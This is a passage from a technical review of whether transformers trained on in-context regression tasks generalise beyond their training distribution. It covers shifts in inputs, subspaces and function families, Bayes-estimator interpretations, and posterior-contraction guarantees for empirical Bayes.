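This is the same fourfold error as in the earlier example, where doubling the inputs made a single gradient step return a slope of 8 instead of 2. When the targets are not a linear function of the inputs, the layer still approaches the best linear prediction. Its weakness is specific to changes in the distribution of the example inputs.

An obvious remedy is to vary that distribution during training. Zhang and colleagues analysed this case too, and for one linear layer it doesn't work. Suppose each context has its own input variance λ in each direction, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer can only multiply u by a fixed number a, so with long contexts it estimates each component of w as aλ times its true value. Its average loss is proportional to

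E[λ(aλ − 1)²],

which is lowest at a = E(λ²)/E(λ³) = 2/6 = 1/3. The layer is right only when λ happens to be 3, and on average it recovers a third of w. Even with unlimited examples, its squared error is a third of what always answering zero would give. More training cannot help, because no single number is the inverse of every variance.

Larger networks can adapt more to changes in their inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional tasks, some with a fixed input covariance and others with random ones. The networks trained on a fixed covariance handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the inputs were two or three times as large. Those trained on random covariances did better on large inputs but still did worse than ordinary least squares at the largest scale.

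Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, multiplied all inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10. The error of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1, while the errors of ordinary least squares and ridge regression stayed nearly constant. Training on inputs at scales 1, 2 and 3 reduced the problem substantially.

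### Training on unusual distributions

*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) covers many kinds of non-Gaussian data, but each network's test data came from the same distribution as its training data. The experiments therefore measure how well transformers fit other training distributions, but they don't test whether a network trained on one distribution works on another.

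The transformers performed about as well as OLS on skewed, all-positive inputs from a Gamma distribution, and on inputs that were each correlated with the one before. So the match with OLS does not depend on inputs being Gaussian or independent, as long as the network trains on the kind of inputs it will later receive.

Changing the distribution of the regression coefficients made more difference. When every coefficient came from an exponential distribution, the transformer beat OLS and ridge regression with up to about 30 examples. With coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but has heavier tails than a Gaussian, its advantage faded at about 25 examples. With coefficient vectors spread evenly over a sphere, it had no advantage.

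Cao and colleagues suggest that the transformer infers the coefficient distribution from the examples in its context. A simpler explanation is that the network learned this distribution during training. Exponential coefficients with mean 1 have a mean square of 2 and a variance of 1, so guessing 1 for every coefficient halves the mean squared error compared with guessing 0, even before the first example arrives. OLS and ridge regression don't use this information. The result is what we would expect from a Bayes estimator under the training prior, and we should therefore expect worse performance if the coefficients later turned negative.

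Some of the apparent robustness to noise may simply come from the transformer learning the noise's average. Four of the five noise distributions (Bernoulli, exponential, Gamma and Poisson) have averages above zero, and the comparison methods can't correct for this because they have no intercept. With Poisson noise, the transformer's advantage grew with the average of the noise, as we would expect if this were the cause.

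In the fifth case, the noise follows a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a mean of zero but infinite variance, so a single extreme target can ruin an OLS fit. The transformer, trained here on absolute instead of squared errors, kept improving with more examples while OLS did not, so it had evidently learned to discount outliers, which OLS never does. With three degrees of freedom, where the variance is finite, the transformer's advantage disappeared.

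### Inputs from an unfamiliar subspace

Making the inputs larger also makes the targets larger, and transformers have trouble with large targets for other reasons. Hill and colleagues avoid this confound in their main experiment by changing only the direction of the inputs.

One experiment used a 12-layer transformer trained on noise-free tasks with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. All training inputs lay in a randomly chosen ten-dimensional subspace A, while the weight vector w could point anywhere. The test inputs came from A, from the subspace B of all vectors perpendicular to A, or from the full space. Inputs from A and B have the same distribution of lengths and produce targets of the same typical size. OLS works equally well in either subspace, since a rotation turns every problem in B into one in A.

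The transformer did well on new tasks with inputs from A, but its error rose steeply on inputs from B. The error increased gradually as the researchers replaced more of each input's A component with its B component. Garg and colleagues had found no such problem when they tested a network on inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace, but they had trained that network on the full space.

OLS restricted to A, which ignores everything outside A, does not correctly describe the transformer either. Hill and colleagues tested this description by projecting each test input onto A and running OLS on the result. This method treats B's contribution to the targets as noise and always predicts zero for inputs entirely in B. The transformer's error on blended inputs did not follow the pattern this method produces.

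Many rules fit the training data, and this failure shows that the network did not learn the one that works everywhere. It doesn't show that training went wrong, because any rule for B is compatible with perfect predictions in A. The first layer multiplies each input by a learned matrix, and inputs from A provide no information about how that matrix should treat inputs from B.

Hill and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with w restricted to A during training and inputs drawn from the full space. The results looked nearly identical, but the theory is different. If w lies in A, then w·x depends only on the part of x in A, so ten noise-free examples are enough to determine w, where OLS needs 20. The networks made use of this restriction. With subspaces of five, ten and fifteen dimensions, their error levelled off once the number of examples reached the subspace's dimension.

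A network that uses its prior this well must fail when w lies in B, because a Bayes estimate always lies in A. In this version, perfect training would therefore produce the same failure, and the failure supports the hypothesis that the network is a Bayes estimator under its training prior.

The claim in the paper's title also rests on a comparison without any shift. The transformers were about as accurate as OLS when there were fewer examples than dimensions, but when there were more, OLS had an error several orders of magnitude lower. Training the transformers two or three times as much made no appreciable difference. Hill and colleagues take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar data.

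That is true of the exact calculation, as the studies of numerical precision also found. But the ridge regression in their comparison also had a much higher error than OLS, and ridge regression is an algorithm. The gap on familiar data rules out exact OLS and little else, so the results in B are much stronger evidence against a general estimator.

### A signature in the activations

Hill and colleagues next asked whether the network's activations differ when the inputs are unfamiliar. For each context, they stacked the activation vectors from just before the final output, one per input, into a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' size each accounts for.

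When inputs came from A, two directions dominated the activations and stayed nearly the same across contexts. Hill and colleagues call this pair a spectral signature. With inputs from B or the full space, the activations spread over more directions, and the leading ones varied between contexts.

To turn this into a test, they pooled 20 contexts to get reference directions and measured how closely the two leading directions of other contexts matched them. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to these scores for some of the contexts from A and marked the region that should contain 95% of such contexts. The table gives the percentage of new contexts that fell inside this region.

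| Network | Inputs from A | Inputs from B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on inputs from A | 94 | 19 |
| Trained on the full space | 91 | 93 |

The second row is a control in which the network had trained on the full space. Inputs from B fell inside the region as often as inputs from A, so the signature reflects whether the network trained on similar inputs, not a peculiarity of subspace B. The signature is a useful but imperfect warning, since about one in five contexts from B would pass as normal.

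The two directions also matter for the output. The final layer uses a single weight vector to compute its prediction from the activations. For contexts from A, the two leading directions accounted for about 90% of that vector's squared length, and the next eight for less than 1%. For contexts from B, the two leading directions accounted for 35% and the next eight for 39%.

These results don't show that losing the signature causes the errors. Contexts with a stronger signature did have lower error, but Hill and colleagues calculated this correlation over contexts from A and B together. The two groups differ in both signature strength and error, so a correlation would appear even if signature strength and error were unrelated within each group. Unfamiliar inputs could cause both the weaker signature and the higher error. Researchers could test for causation by pushing the activations for inputs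 from B back towards the usual directions and checking whether the predictions improve.

### Directions that training covers

Transformers trained on part of a sphere sometimes worked on all of it, as Goddard and colleagues found with wide caps, but transformers trained on a subspace failed outside it. The difference may be due to the span of the training vectors, which is the set of all points that combinations of them can reach. Vectors in a cap span the whole space, while combinations of vectors in a subspace never leave it.

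Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, made this idea precise for one layer of linear attention. They compared two training distributions. In one, all task vectors came from a single r-dimensional subspace. In the other, each came from one of two perpendicular r-dimensional subspaces, chosen at random. The test tasks came from a third subspace, tilted by an angle θ from the first towards the second.

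After training on the single subspace, the layer's squared error with very long contexts is

r sin²θ + σ².

Apart from the noise variance σ², the error is 25% of the error from always answering zero when w is at 30° to the training subspace, 75% at 60° and 100% at 90°. With long contexts, the layer projects its estimate of w onto the training subspace, and the formula gives the error from the part that the projection removes.

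After training on both subspaces, the layer projects onto their combined span, which contains the test subspace at every angle. The error can then come as close to σ² as we like if the contexts are long enough. To bring the excess below δ, it is sufficient for the number of examples to exceed

(2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1).

When r = 5 and there is no noise, more than 99 examples bring the error below a tenth of what always answering zero would give, and more than 1,089 bring it below a hundredth. This holds even though tasks between the two subspaces have zero probability in training.

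The linear layer owes this success to being too simple to learn the real structure of its training tasks. Suppose every training task has two components and takes the form (a, 0) or (0, b), and the new task is w = (1, 1). The layer recovers both components because training varied each of them. The Bayes estimator assumes that one component must be zero. With noisy data, it compares the best fit of each form, and with enough examples, chance differences make one form look far more probable. Its estimate then ends up near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and more data don't restore the missing component.

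A complete transformer could learn that structure, but Kwon and colleagues found that a six-layer GPT-2-style network also generalised to the span. They used two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space and contexts of 150 noise-free examples. The specialised solution would have helped little here, because it needs six examples to identify the right subspace and solve the task exactly, while a method that works on the whole span needs ten. The two therefore differ only at the start of the context. When the same kind of network was trained on a single subspace, its error at each angle matched the formula.

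Similar networks trained on three cosine curves separately could also fit mixtures of all three, but a network trained on only one of them could not. The same happened with a family of polynomials. Kwon and colleagues also proved that a small weight adjustment, just large enough to add the r missing directions, would extend a layer trained on one subspace to the span of that subspace and a second one.

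Input shifts do much more damage in this model than shifts of the task vectors, which can never make it do worse than always answering zero. If the training inputs have variance 1 in some directions and a tiny variance ε in the others, the layer learns to multiply its rough estimate by about 1/ε in the low-variance directions. When test inputs have variance 1 in those directions, the estimate is too large by that factor and the squared error grows as 1/ε², a factor of about 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

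### Does the span explain the caps?

The span accounts well for the results of Hill and colleagues. When w is restricted to A, training covers a single subspace and the test tasks lie at 90° to it, where the formula predicts complete failure. Similarly, when the inputs are restricted to A, the part of w in B never affects a training target, so the network gets no training in estimating it. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with two subspaces shows that the gap can disappear when training covers the missing directions, even if no single task combines them.

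The caps are a harder test. A linear attention layer depends on its training tasks only through the average of wwᵀ, which is the same for w and −w. Training on half of the sphere therefore produces the same layer as training on the whole sphere, and that layer works equally well on both halves. But Goddard and colleagues' transformers had to be trained on a cap of about 120° to work everywhere on the sphere.

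Narrower caps make the conflict sharper. Even a 15° cap spans the whole space, although with 50 examples a linear layer would keep only about a quarter of its rough estimate in directions perpendicular to the cap's axis. The layer would be exactly as accurate at the opposite pole as at the centre of the cap, because reversing the sign of every target reverses the sign of the layer's prediction, but the transformers failed at that pole.

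One likely reason for the difference is that a transformer can learn a default guess, such as the vector at the centre of a narrow cap, which makes its estimate worse when the true w points the other way. A single linear attention layer can only output zero when it is given no examples. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that such a layer cannot make full use of a nonzero average task, and that adding a small linear network after it removes this limitation. Their own task distributions were all centred on zero, so a default guess would not have helped their networks.

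The span account also doesn't explain why networks fail on larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues trained networks on lines with both positive and negative slopes and intercepts. Together these lines span every possible line, yet the networks failed when the coefficients were several times larger than in training. A linear layer that fit the training lines would also have fit lines with larger coefficients.

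For complete transformers, covering every direction in training looks necessary but not sufficient. The evidence fits a stricter condition, that training must include each direction with both signs and at roughly the sizes that occur in the test. Hill's subspaces lack whole directions, a hemisphere lacks one sign along its axis, and Naim's lines lack large coefficients. Kwon's two subspaces meet the condition, and the networks trained on them succeeded on new combinations.

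In a 120° cap, the component of w along the axis ranges from −0.5 to 1, while at the opposite pole it is −1. Training on negative values at most half as large was apparently enough. Neither the span nor the need for both signs explains why the threshold for caps is near −0.5, or why it was the same in three dimensions as in ten.

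## Can it learn a kind of function it was not trained on?

Most of the tests so far changed the weights w or the inputs x but kept the formula y = w·x. A harder test changes the formula to one from a different family of functions. For example, a network might be trained on linear functions and then tested on y = w·x², where x² is the vector of squared inputs.

OLS itself fails this test on quadratic functions. With inputs from a standard normal distribution, x and x² are uncorrelated, because the average of x³ is zero. The best linear fit to y = w·x² is therefore zero everywhere, and more data cannot improve it. So a network that fails on quadratic functions may still have learned a general estimator for linear ones.

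A network trained on several families of functions might succeed on a new task either by choosing among the estimators it has already learned or by learning a new one. For example, a network that can fit both linear and quadratic functions might use the examples to decide which kind of fit to apply. Learning a new estimator would mean fitting functions that none of the learned ones can fit.

### Choosing among trained families

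Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied this choice in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a network the same size as Garg and colleagues' on about a billion sequences. For each sequence, the training program picked one of two families at random and drew a function from it. In one experiment, both families consisted of linear functions of 20 inputs, but "dense" functions used all 20 weights and "sparse" ones had only two nonzero weights.

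With 16 examples, the network trained on both families was about as accurate on each as a network trained on that family alone. The networks trained on one family did badly on the other. The results were similar for a mixture of linear functions and small neural networks. Not knowing the family in advance therefore barely reduced accuracy. Theorists have also studied this kind of adaptation for mixtures of easy and hard tasks. Smaller networks adapted less well. On sparse functions, one with 1.2 million parameters did clearly worse than the main network, which had 9.5 million.

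Panwar and colleagues argue that a network does not need a separate step in which it recognises the family. The Bayes estimator for a mixture is

prediction = Σᵢ βᵢ × (Bayes prediction for family i), with βᵢ proportional to αᵢ pᵢ(data),

where αᵢ is the family's share of the training tasks and pᵢ(data) is the probability of the examples under that family. As examples accumulate, the weight βᵢ of the correct family approaches one.

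The test used linear tasks with ten inputs. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the other nine weights came from a standard normal distribution. If the first example has x₁ = 1 and y = 3, and the squares of its other nine inputs add up to 9, the odds in favour of the first family are exp(6x₁y/9) = e², or about 7.4 to 1. The Bayes estimate of the first weight is then 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 = 2.28, a value that occurs in neither family. At every sample size, the weights implied by the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the Bayes estimate for the mixture of the two families.

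In a similar experiment with sums of sine and cosine waves, Panwar and colleagues traced an apparent preference for simple functions to the training data. Given few examples, networks trained on a mixture of function families favoured low frequencies, which occurred in more of the training functions. When high frequencies were made more common in training, the networks favoured those instead.

One result from Yadlowsky and colleagues fits the exact Bayes formula less well. They took the network trained on both dense and sparse functions and tested it on vectors with other numbers of nonzero weights. At around four, its predictions lay between those of the two specialists. The ideal estimator would give the sparse family zero probability, because no vector with two nonzero weights can exactly fit 16 noise-free examples from a vector with four. The network apparently behaved as if the data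 contained noise, so a small misfit did not rule out the sparse family. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) says that how transformers select the right rule internally is still an open question.

### Sums of trained functions

Yadlowsky and colleagues next trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and cosine curves of one input. It fitted both kinds well, but its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were reasonable only when the line or the curve dominated, and were erratic when both contributed substantially. Predictions also broke down for cosines with frequencies far from the training average of 1. Fewer than about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to learn.

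In a follow-up, *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how much extra coverage a network needs. All their networks trained on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. In addition, the baseline network trained on multiples of sin 3x, and a second network trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x. The table gives their mean squared errors with 31 to 40 examples.

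| Test function | Baseline | Trained on one kind of sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| sin x and sin 2x | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.09 |
| All four | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0.36 |

Training on one kind of sum made the network much better at most of the others, including sums of all four functions. A Bayes estimator under the training prior would not improve this way, because adding sums of sin x and sin 2x to the prior still leaves a sum of sin x and cos 2x with probability zero. The second network had therefore learned something broader than its training distribution, even though it could have solved most of its training tasks by choosing a single function.

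The baseline's failure is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' finding that networks trained on three cosine curves separately could fit mixtures of them. Their experiments used long contexts, which leave little to gain from a specialised solution. This may partly explain the difference, but no experiment has tested it.

Zhang and colleagues report a smaller benefit for products of functions. Training on one product reduced the error on the unseen product of sin x and cos 2x from 0.023 to 0.008, and training on four reduced it to 0.002. But the baseline had an error of 0.027 on the product of sin x and cos x, which is puzzling because that product equals half of sin 2x, which the baseline had trained on. The products in the experiment may not have followed the stated formula, so these results deserve less weight than those for sums.

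The group also fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to fit functions. Despite this earlier training, it too failed on compositions of functions when its fine-tuning data contained none, but it succeeded on new compositions when the data included a few kinds.

### Linear answers to quadratic questions

When a transformer fails on a new kind of function, it helps to know what it does instead. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three transformers, each on one family of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions, the quadratic functions w·x², or small neural networks with one hidden layer. They tested each transformer on all three families and compared it with a model from its own training family, fitted to the test examples by gradient descent.

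Given enough examples, the transformer's error on an unfamiliar family was close to that of the fitted model. The transformer trained on linear functions thus behaved much like a linear fit on quadratic data. On unfamiliar functions, the networks trained on linear and quadratic functions also had a peak in error at 20 examples, as OLS does with noisy targets.

Wang and colleagues rightly present this as a limit on in-context learning. It is also evidence that the linear network had learned something like OLS, since OLS gives the same kind of answer on quadratic data. Similar errors do not prove that the two made the same predictions, but the shared peak makes a coincidence less likely.

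Networks trained on linear functions did badly on quadratic functions and neural networks, and increasing the number of training weight vectors from 1,000 to 1,000,000 did not help. Wang and colleagues say that this refutes the finding of Raventós and colleagues that enough training tasks produce generalisation. But both results can be true, because Raventós and colleagues tested new weight vectors from the same Gaussian as the training vectors, and more linear tasks give a network no information about quadratic ones.

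The researchers then trained one network on all three families and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and the sums w₁·x² + w₂·x. On each new family, its error was close to that of the best specialist. For the sums, the quadratic part accounts for three quarters of the mean squared target, so a perfect quadratic fit would leave a quarter unexplained. An estimator that combined the linear and quadratic families could fit the sum exactly from 40 noise-free examples, but the network did no better than if it had chosen one of the estimators it learned in training.

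### Why the best-fitting family wins

Wang and colleagues support this finding with a theorem about an ideal estimator. Its training tasks are all linear and fall into groups, each with a typical weight vector and a typical input mean. The estimate is a weighted average over the groups, and for two groups A and B the ratio of their weights after seeing the examples is

(weight of A)/(weight of B) = (original ratio) × exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

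The term Ψ_μ favours the group whose typical inputs are closer to those in the context. The theorem shows that, under some conditions on the data, Ψ_w is at least zero if group A's typical function has a lower average squared error on the examples than group B's, so Ψ_w does not favour the group with the worse fit. In simulations with data from a small neural network, which no linear function fits exactly, groups with lower errors had larger weights, as expected.

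The theorem follows from Bayes' rule and holds for any architecture, so it doesn't show that a transformer computes these weights. It also covers a narrower choice than the experiments do, because every group in it consists of linear functions and gives some probability to every possible w. With many examples, the choice of group therefore stops mattering, since all the groups lead to the same linear fit.

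The likelihood ratio explains the choice between linear and quadratic functions more directly. If the noise variance is σ² and one family's mean squared error after fitting is higher than the other's by Δ, then n examples favour the better family by a factor of roughly exp(nΔ/2σ²). With Δ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, each example multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 20 examples multiply them by nearly 500 million. This happens even if both families are wrong, as in the earlier fair-coin example.

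### New labels without a new rule

Language models can often classify sentences even when the example labels in the prompt are meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues argue that the model applies a familiar rule to find an example similar to the new sentence, then copies that example's label. If so, this success doesn't show that the model learned a new task.

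They built a small version of this process. Each input x had a class number, found by multiplying w·x by 0.4 and rounding down. Adding a shift s, which was the same for every example in a context, gave the label's position in a fixed list of vectors. To solve a task, a network could estimate w, find an earlier input in the same class and copy its label.

Networks trained on a wider range of shifts did better with labels they had never seen. The one trained on shifts from 100 to 2,000 could use labels from positions above 3,000. But when the researchers replaced w·x with a quadratic rule and kept the labels in the context, even the widest range of training labels did not help. The networks had learned to copy arbitrary labels, but they still needed a familiar rule to decide which one to copy.

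The group also tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two language models trained on ordinary text. Each input was the model's internal vector for a randomly chosen word, and a random linear rule assigned it one of ten label words. With up to 1,000 examples, both models stayed close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing. They did much better when the same input had already appeared with its label and they could copy it.

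This is weak evidence about new rules in general. In the Llama-3-8B test, the rule depended on only 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each vector, and predicting ordinary text seldom requires a model to treat those numbers separately. A transformer trained on such tasks did solve them, but its vectors had only 20 numbers, which made the problem much easier. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that their findings might not apply to larger language models, whose training data include a far wider range of tasks.

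### New families from familiar parts

Panwar and colleagues found that transformers can sometimes generalise to families of functions that were absent from training. Each function took ten inputs, which give 55 possible products of two inputs, counting squares. A family consisted of the weighted sums of a fixed set of ten products. The researchers trained the networks on K families chosen in advance, with K between 10 and 5,000, and tested them on others. Even 5,000 families are a tiny fraction of the roughly 29 billion possible ones.

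With small K, the networks did badly on new sets. As K grew, their error on new sets approached that of OLS using all 55 products, and then that of lasso, which can exploit most of the weights being zero. Meanwhile, their error on the training sets rose until it almost equaled their error on new sets.

This differs from the Bayes estimator under the training prior, which would consider only the K listed sets. The networks with large K instead behaved like one trained on all possible sets, so they were somewhat less accurate on familiar families but much more accurate on new ones. Raventós and colleagues found the same trade-off with lists of weight vectors. Here too the wider solution may not last, because Panwar and colleagues saw some networks later return to the listed families.

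These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues. The new families in Panwar's experiment were combinations of products that had mostly appeared in training. With K = 10, about seven of the 55 products would on average be missing from every training set, but with K = 40 there is only about a 2% chance that any are missing. Wang's linear tasks never included a squared input. A network can learn to weight the 55 products in any combination and still be unable to use a term that never appeared in training.

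However, networks cannot always combine functions they trained on separately. Yadlowsky's lines and cosines occurred in training, as did both parts of Wang's sums, but the networks failed to combine them. Those networks trained on only two or three families, and none of their training tasks added functions from different families. Panwar's networks trained on many overlapping combinations, which made it harder to store every family and easier to learn one method for all of them. The networks trained on a single kind of sine sum also succeeded, which suggests that a network may need very few combinations if the parts are simple.

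### Recent work on nonlinear functions

In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer whose early layers turn each input x into the powers 1, x, x², …, xᵈ. A final linear attention layer then approximates least squares on these powers. This transformer can fit new polynomials up to degree d but can only approximate those of higher degree. For example, if d = 2 and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best fit to x³ is 0.6x, which leaves 16% of the mean squared target unexplained. A network may therefore appear to handle a new family simply because its existing features approximate it well. The paper's error bounds assume that test functions come from the training distribution.

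Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, compared the attention in trained networks with the estimator that suits each family. They write a prediction as

Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ,

where K(x, xᵢ) is the weight that example i receives when the new input is x. For linear functions, the appropriate weights are those of OLS. For smooth nonlinear functions that depend on only a few directions of the input, they are positive, add up to one, and are largest for examples close to x along those directions. In both cases, the attention scores in the last layer of the trained networks correlated strongly with the appropriate weights.

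The two sets of weights give very different predictions on unfamiliar functions. If the examples lie on y = 2x with inputs between −1 and 1, OLS predicts 6 at x = 3, while an average with positive weights can't exceed 2. A network that has learned only one of these estimators will therefore make systematic errors on functions that need the other.

One proposed remedy is to train on relations between tasks. In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) train a model on pairs of tasks to predict how one function changes into another. At test time, the model starts from a familiar function and applies a kind of change it has learned. For instance, adding one term to a degree-eight polynomial can produce a degree-nine polynomial. The method substantially outperformed existing methods on higher-degree polynomials, new compositions and parameters outside the training range.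 But it works only if such a change connects the new task to a familiar one, and Ousherovitch and Wang built the search for that connection into the method.

A possible counterexample, on a different kind of task, is the transformer in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), which receives points from an unknown distribution and generates more points like them. Its training data came from a drawing of a face with an outline and eyes but no mouth. When the context contained points from a smiling mouth, the model generated new points along that curve, so it evidently did more than reproduce the training drawing. However, it could do this by staying close to the points in its context, whereas a network that fits a new family of functions must also predict targets for inputs far from any example.

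## Can training on one task distribution give an estimator that works for all?

A network that perfectly fits its training prior can still be a general estimator, provided the prior puts some probability near every possible true parameter. As observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter, even if the prior made that parameter very improbable. This is a standard result in Bayesian statistics called posterior contraction, and it means that Bayes estimators with quite different priors give nearly the same answers when they have enough data.

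### How data outweigh a prior

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The prior gives this value a probability of one in a million and puts all the rest on a fair coin. On average, each toss adds

0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 70%. After about 168 tosses the two values are equally probable, and after 336 the odds are a million to one in favour of the truth. If the prior had given 70% no weight at all, no number of tosses would have helped.

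For a continuous parameter, every single value has probability zero, so what matters is the weight of a small region around the truth. Roughly, n observations can locate the truth to within a distance ε if the prior gives the region of that radius a weight of at least e^(−nε²). With D parameters and a prior density p(w), the region's weight is about p(w)ε^D, and the condition becomes

nε² ≥ D log(1/ε) + log(1/p(w)).

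If the true w is improbable under the prior, the right-hand side gains a term log(1/p(w)), which also appears in Azizian and Hasan's bound for heavy-tailed priors. This term stays fixed as the number of observations n increases, while the left-hand side grows. A prior can therefore dominate the estimate after ten observations but have little effect after ten thousand.

### Estimating many rates at once

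Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, turn this idea into a guarantee for Poisson empirical Bayes. For example, an insurer might know how many accidents each of n drivers had last year and want to estimate each driver's underlying rate θᵢ. The count Xᵢ follows a Poisson distribution with mean θᵢ, and the rates come independently from an unknown distribution G₀ on [0, A].

Someone who knew G₀ could use the Bayes estimate for a driver with x accidents,

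θ_G(x) = (x + 1) f_G(x + 1) / f_G(x), with G = G₀,

where f_G(x) is the overall probability of the count x when rates come from G. If half of all drivers have a rate of 1 and half a rate of 3, this gives 2.83 for a driver with four accidents and 1.24 for a driver with none. The raw counts, 4 and 0, are much worse estimates. An empirical Bayes method tries to get the same benefit without knowing G₀, by learning about it from the other drivers' counts.

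The regret of such a method is its extra mean squared error compared with the Bayes estimate for the true G₀:

Regret = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θ_G₀(Xᵢ))² ].

In this problem, a task is a distribution of rates, G₀, and its dataset is the n counts. A general estimator must have low regret for every G₀ on the interval.

A strong classical method searches for the distribution of rates that makes the observed counts most probable, then applies the Bayes formula with that distribution. It must repeat the search for every new dataset. In 2025, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy found that a transformer trained on simulated data was more accurate and took a tiny fraction of the time per dataset. Cannella and colleagues set out to explain how one fixed network could adapt to different distributions of rates.

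### A simple prior that covers every distribution

The training program makes a new distribution of rates for each dataset by drawing k possible rates uniformly between 0 and A and assigning them random weights that add up to one. It then draws n rates from this distribution and a count for each rate, and the network learns to predict the rates from the counts. The number k is proportional to log n / log log n, so it grows very slowly with n.

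Cannella and colleagues prove that the Bayes estimator under this training prior satisfies

Regret ≤ C log³n / (n (log log n)²)

for every G₀ on the interval, where C depends on A and on the constant used to set k. No method can guarantee a worst-case regret of a lower order than (log n / log log n)² / n, so the bound is within a factor of about log n of the best possible.

Most distributions that this theorem covers, such as smooth ones, never occur in training, because each training distribution is limited to k values. But the network receives only counts, and Poisson noise blurs the differences between distributions of rates. If two distributions have the same moments up to order L, they give almost the same distribution of counts, with a difference of roughly A^L/L!. The factorial grows so fast that matching a few moments is enough, and a distribution with a few possible rates can do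 that. The training prior therefore puts weight near every G₀, when closeness is measured by the distribution of counts.

The proof uses the fact that the Bayes estimate for driver i equals θ_G(Xᵢ), with G replaced by the posterior mean of the rate distribution given the other n − 1 counts. This reduces the problem of making n estimates to learning one distribution.

Posterior contraction then bounds the error in the estimated distribution of counts. To come close to a given G₀, the training program has to draw about k rates and k weights near their target values. Each lands near its target with probability roughly a power of 1/n, so all of them do with probability about exp(−c k log n), or exp(−c′ log²n / log log n). By the condition on prior weight, the squared distance between the estimated and true distributions is then at most of order log²n / (n log log n).

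The last step converts an error in the distribution of counts into an error in the estimated rates. Because the Bayes formula is a ratio of the probabilities of neighbouring counts, the conversion multiplies the squared distance by at most about log n / log log n, and the product is the bound in the theorem.

No other estimator does at least as well as the Bayes estimator for every G₀ and better for some. The classical search lacks this advantage when A is an integer of at least 3.

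### Does the transformer compute this estimator?

The theorem applies to the exact Bayes estimator, so it covers a transformer only if the transformer closely approximates that estimator. Cannella and colleagues assume that it does and support the assumption with two kinds of experiment.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on datasets of 512 counts with A = 50 and k = 10, then tested it on two new kinds of distribution. Some put random weights on a grid of 500 rates, and others came from passing random numbers through randomly chosen neural networks. On datasets of 512 counts, the transformer had lower regret than the classical method in both cases. No training distribution had more than ten possible rates, so the transformer can't have succeeded by recognising distributions from training. But the researchers averaged regret over the test distributions, while the theorem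 concerns the worst one.

The other experiment compares transformers directly with the exact Bayes estimator. That estimator is hard to compute for the full training prior, so Cannella and colleagues trained separate transformers on only 2, 5 or 10 distributions of rates. From 2,000 random sets of distributions, they chose those on which the Bayes estimator had the highest regret, so that a transformer would not seem close to it merely because both were nearly perfect. The mean squared distance between the transformers and the Bayes estimator was small compared with that regret.

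In this experiment, the exact Bayes estimator is a stored-task estimator for a list of at most ten tasks. Raventós and colleagues had already found that transformers follow the stored-task estimator when the list is short. The close match therefore supports the assumption in the case where it is easiest to satisfy. It does not show how closely a transformer approximates the Bayes estimator under the prior the theorem requires.

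### How accurate does the network have to be?

A general estimator has to be accurate even on tasks that were rare in training, where large errors hardly affect the training loss. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, give a bound that shows how much this matters. For training tasks from π and test tasks from μ,

test error ≤ 4R √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E) + 2 × (error of the Bayes estimator on the test tasks).

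Here R is a limit on the size of the functions, and E is the network's excess error over the Bayes estimator on training tasks. The quantity χ²(μ, π) + 1 measures the shift as the average, over training tasks, of the squared ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability. If all test tasks come from a region that made up 1% of training, and their relative frequencies are the same as in training, the ratio is 100 inside the region and zero elsewhere. The average of its square is then 0.01 × 100² = 100, so E must be 100 times smaller to give the same bound as with no shift.

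Only the square-root term depends on the size of the shift, and training a large enough network on enough data can make that term as small as needed. Posterior contraction controls the other term for every task in the support of the training prior. A task is in the support if the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of it.

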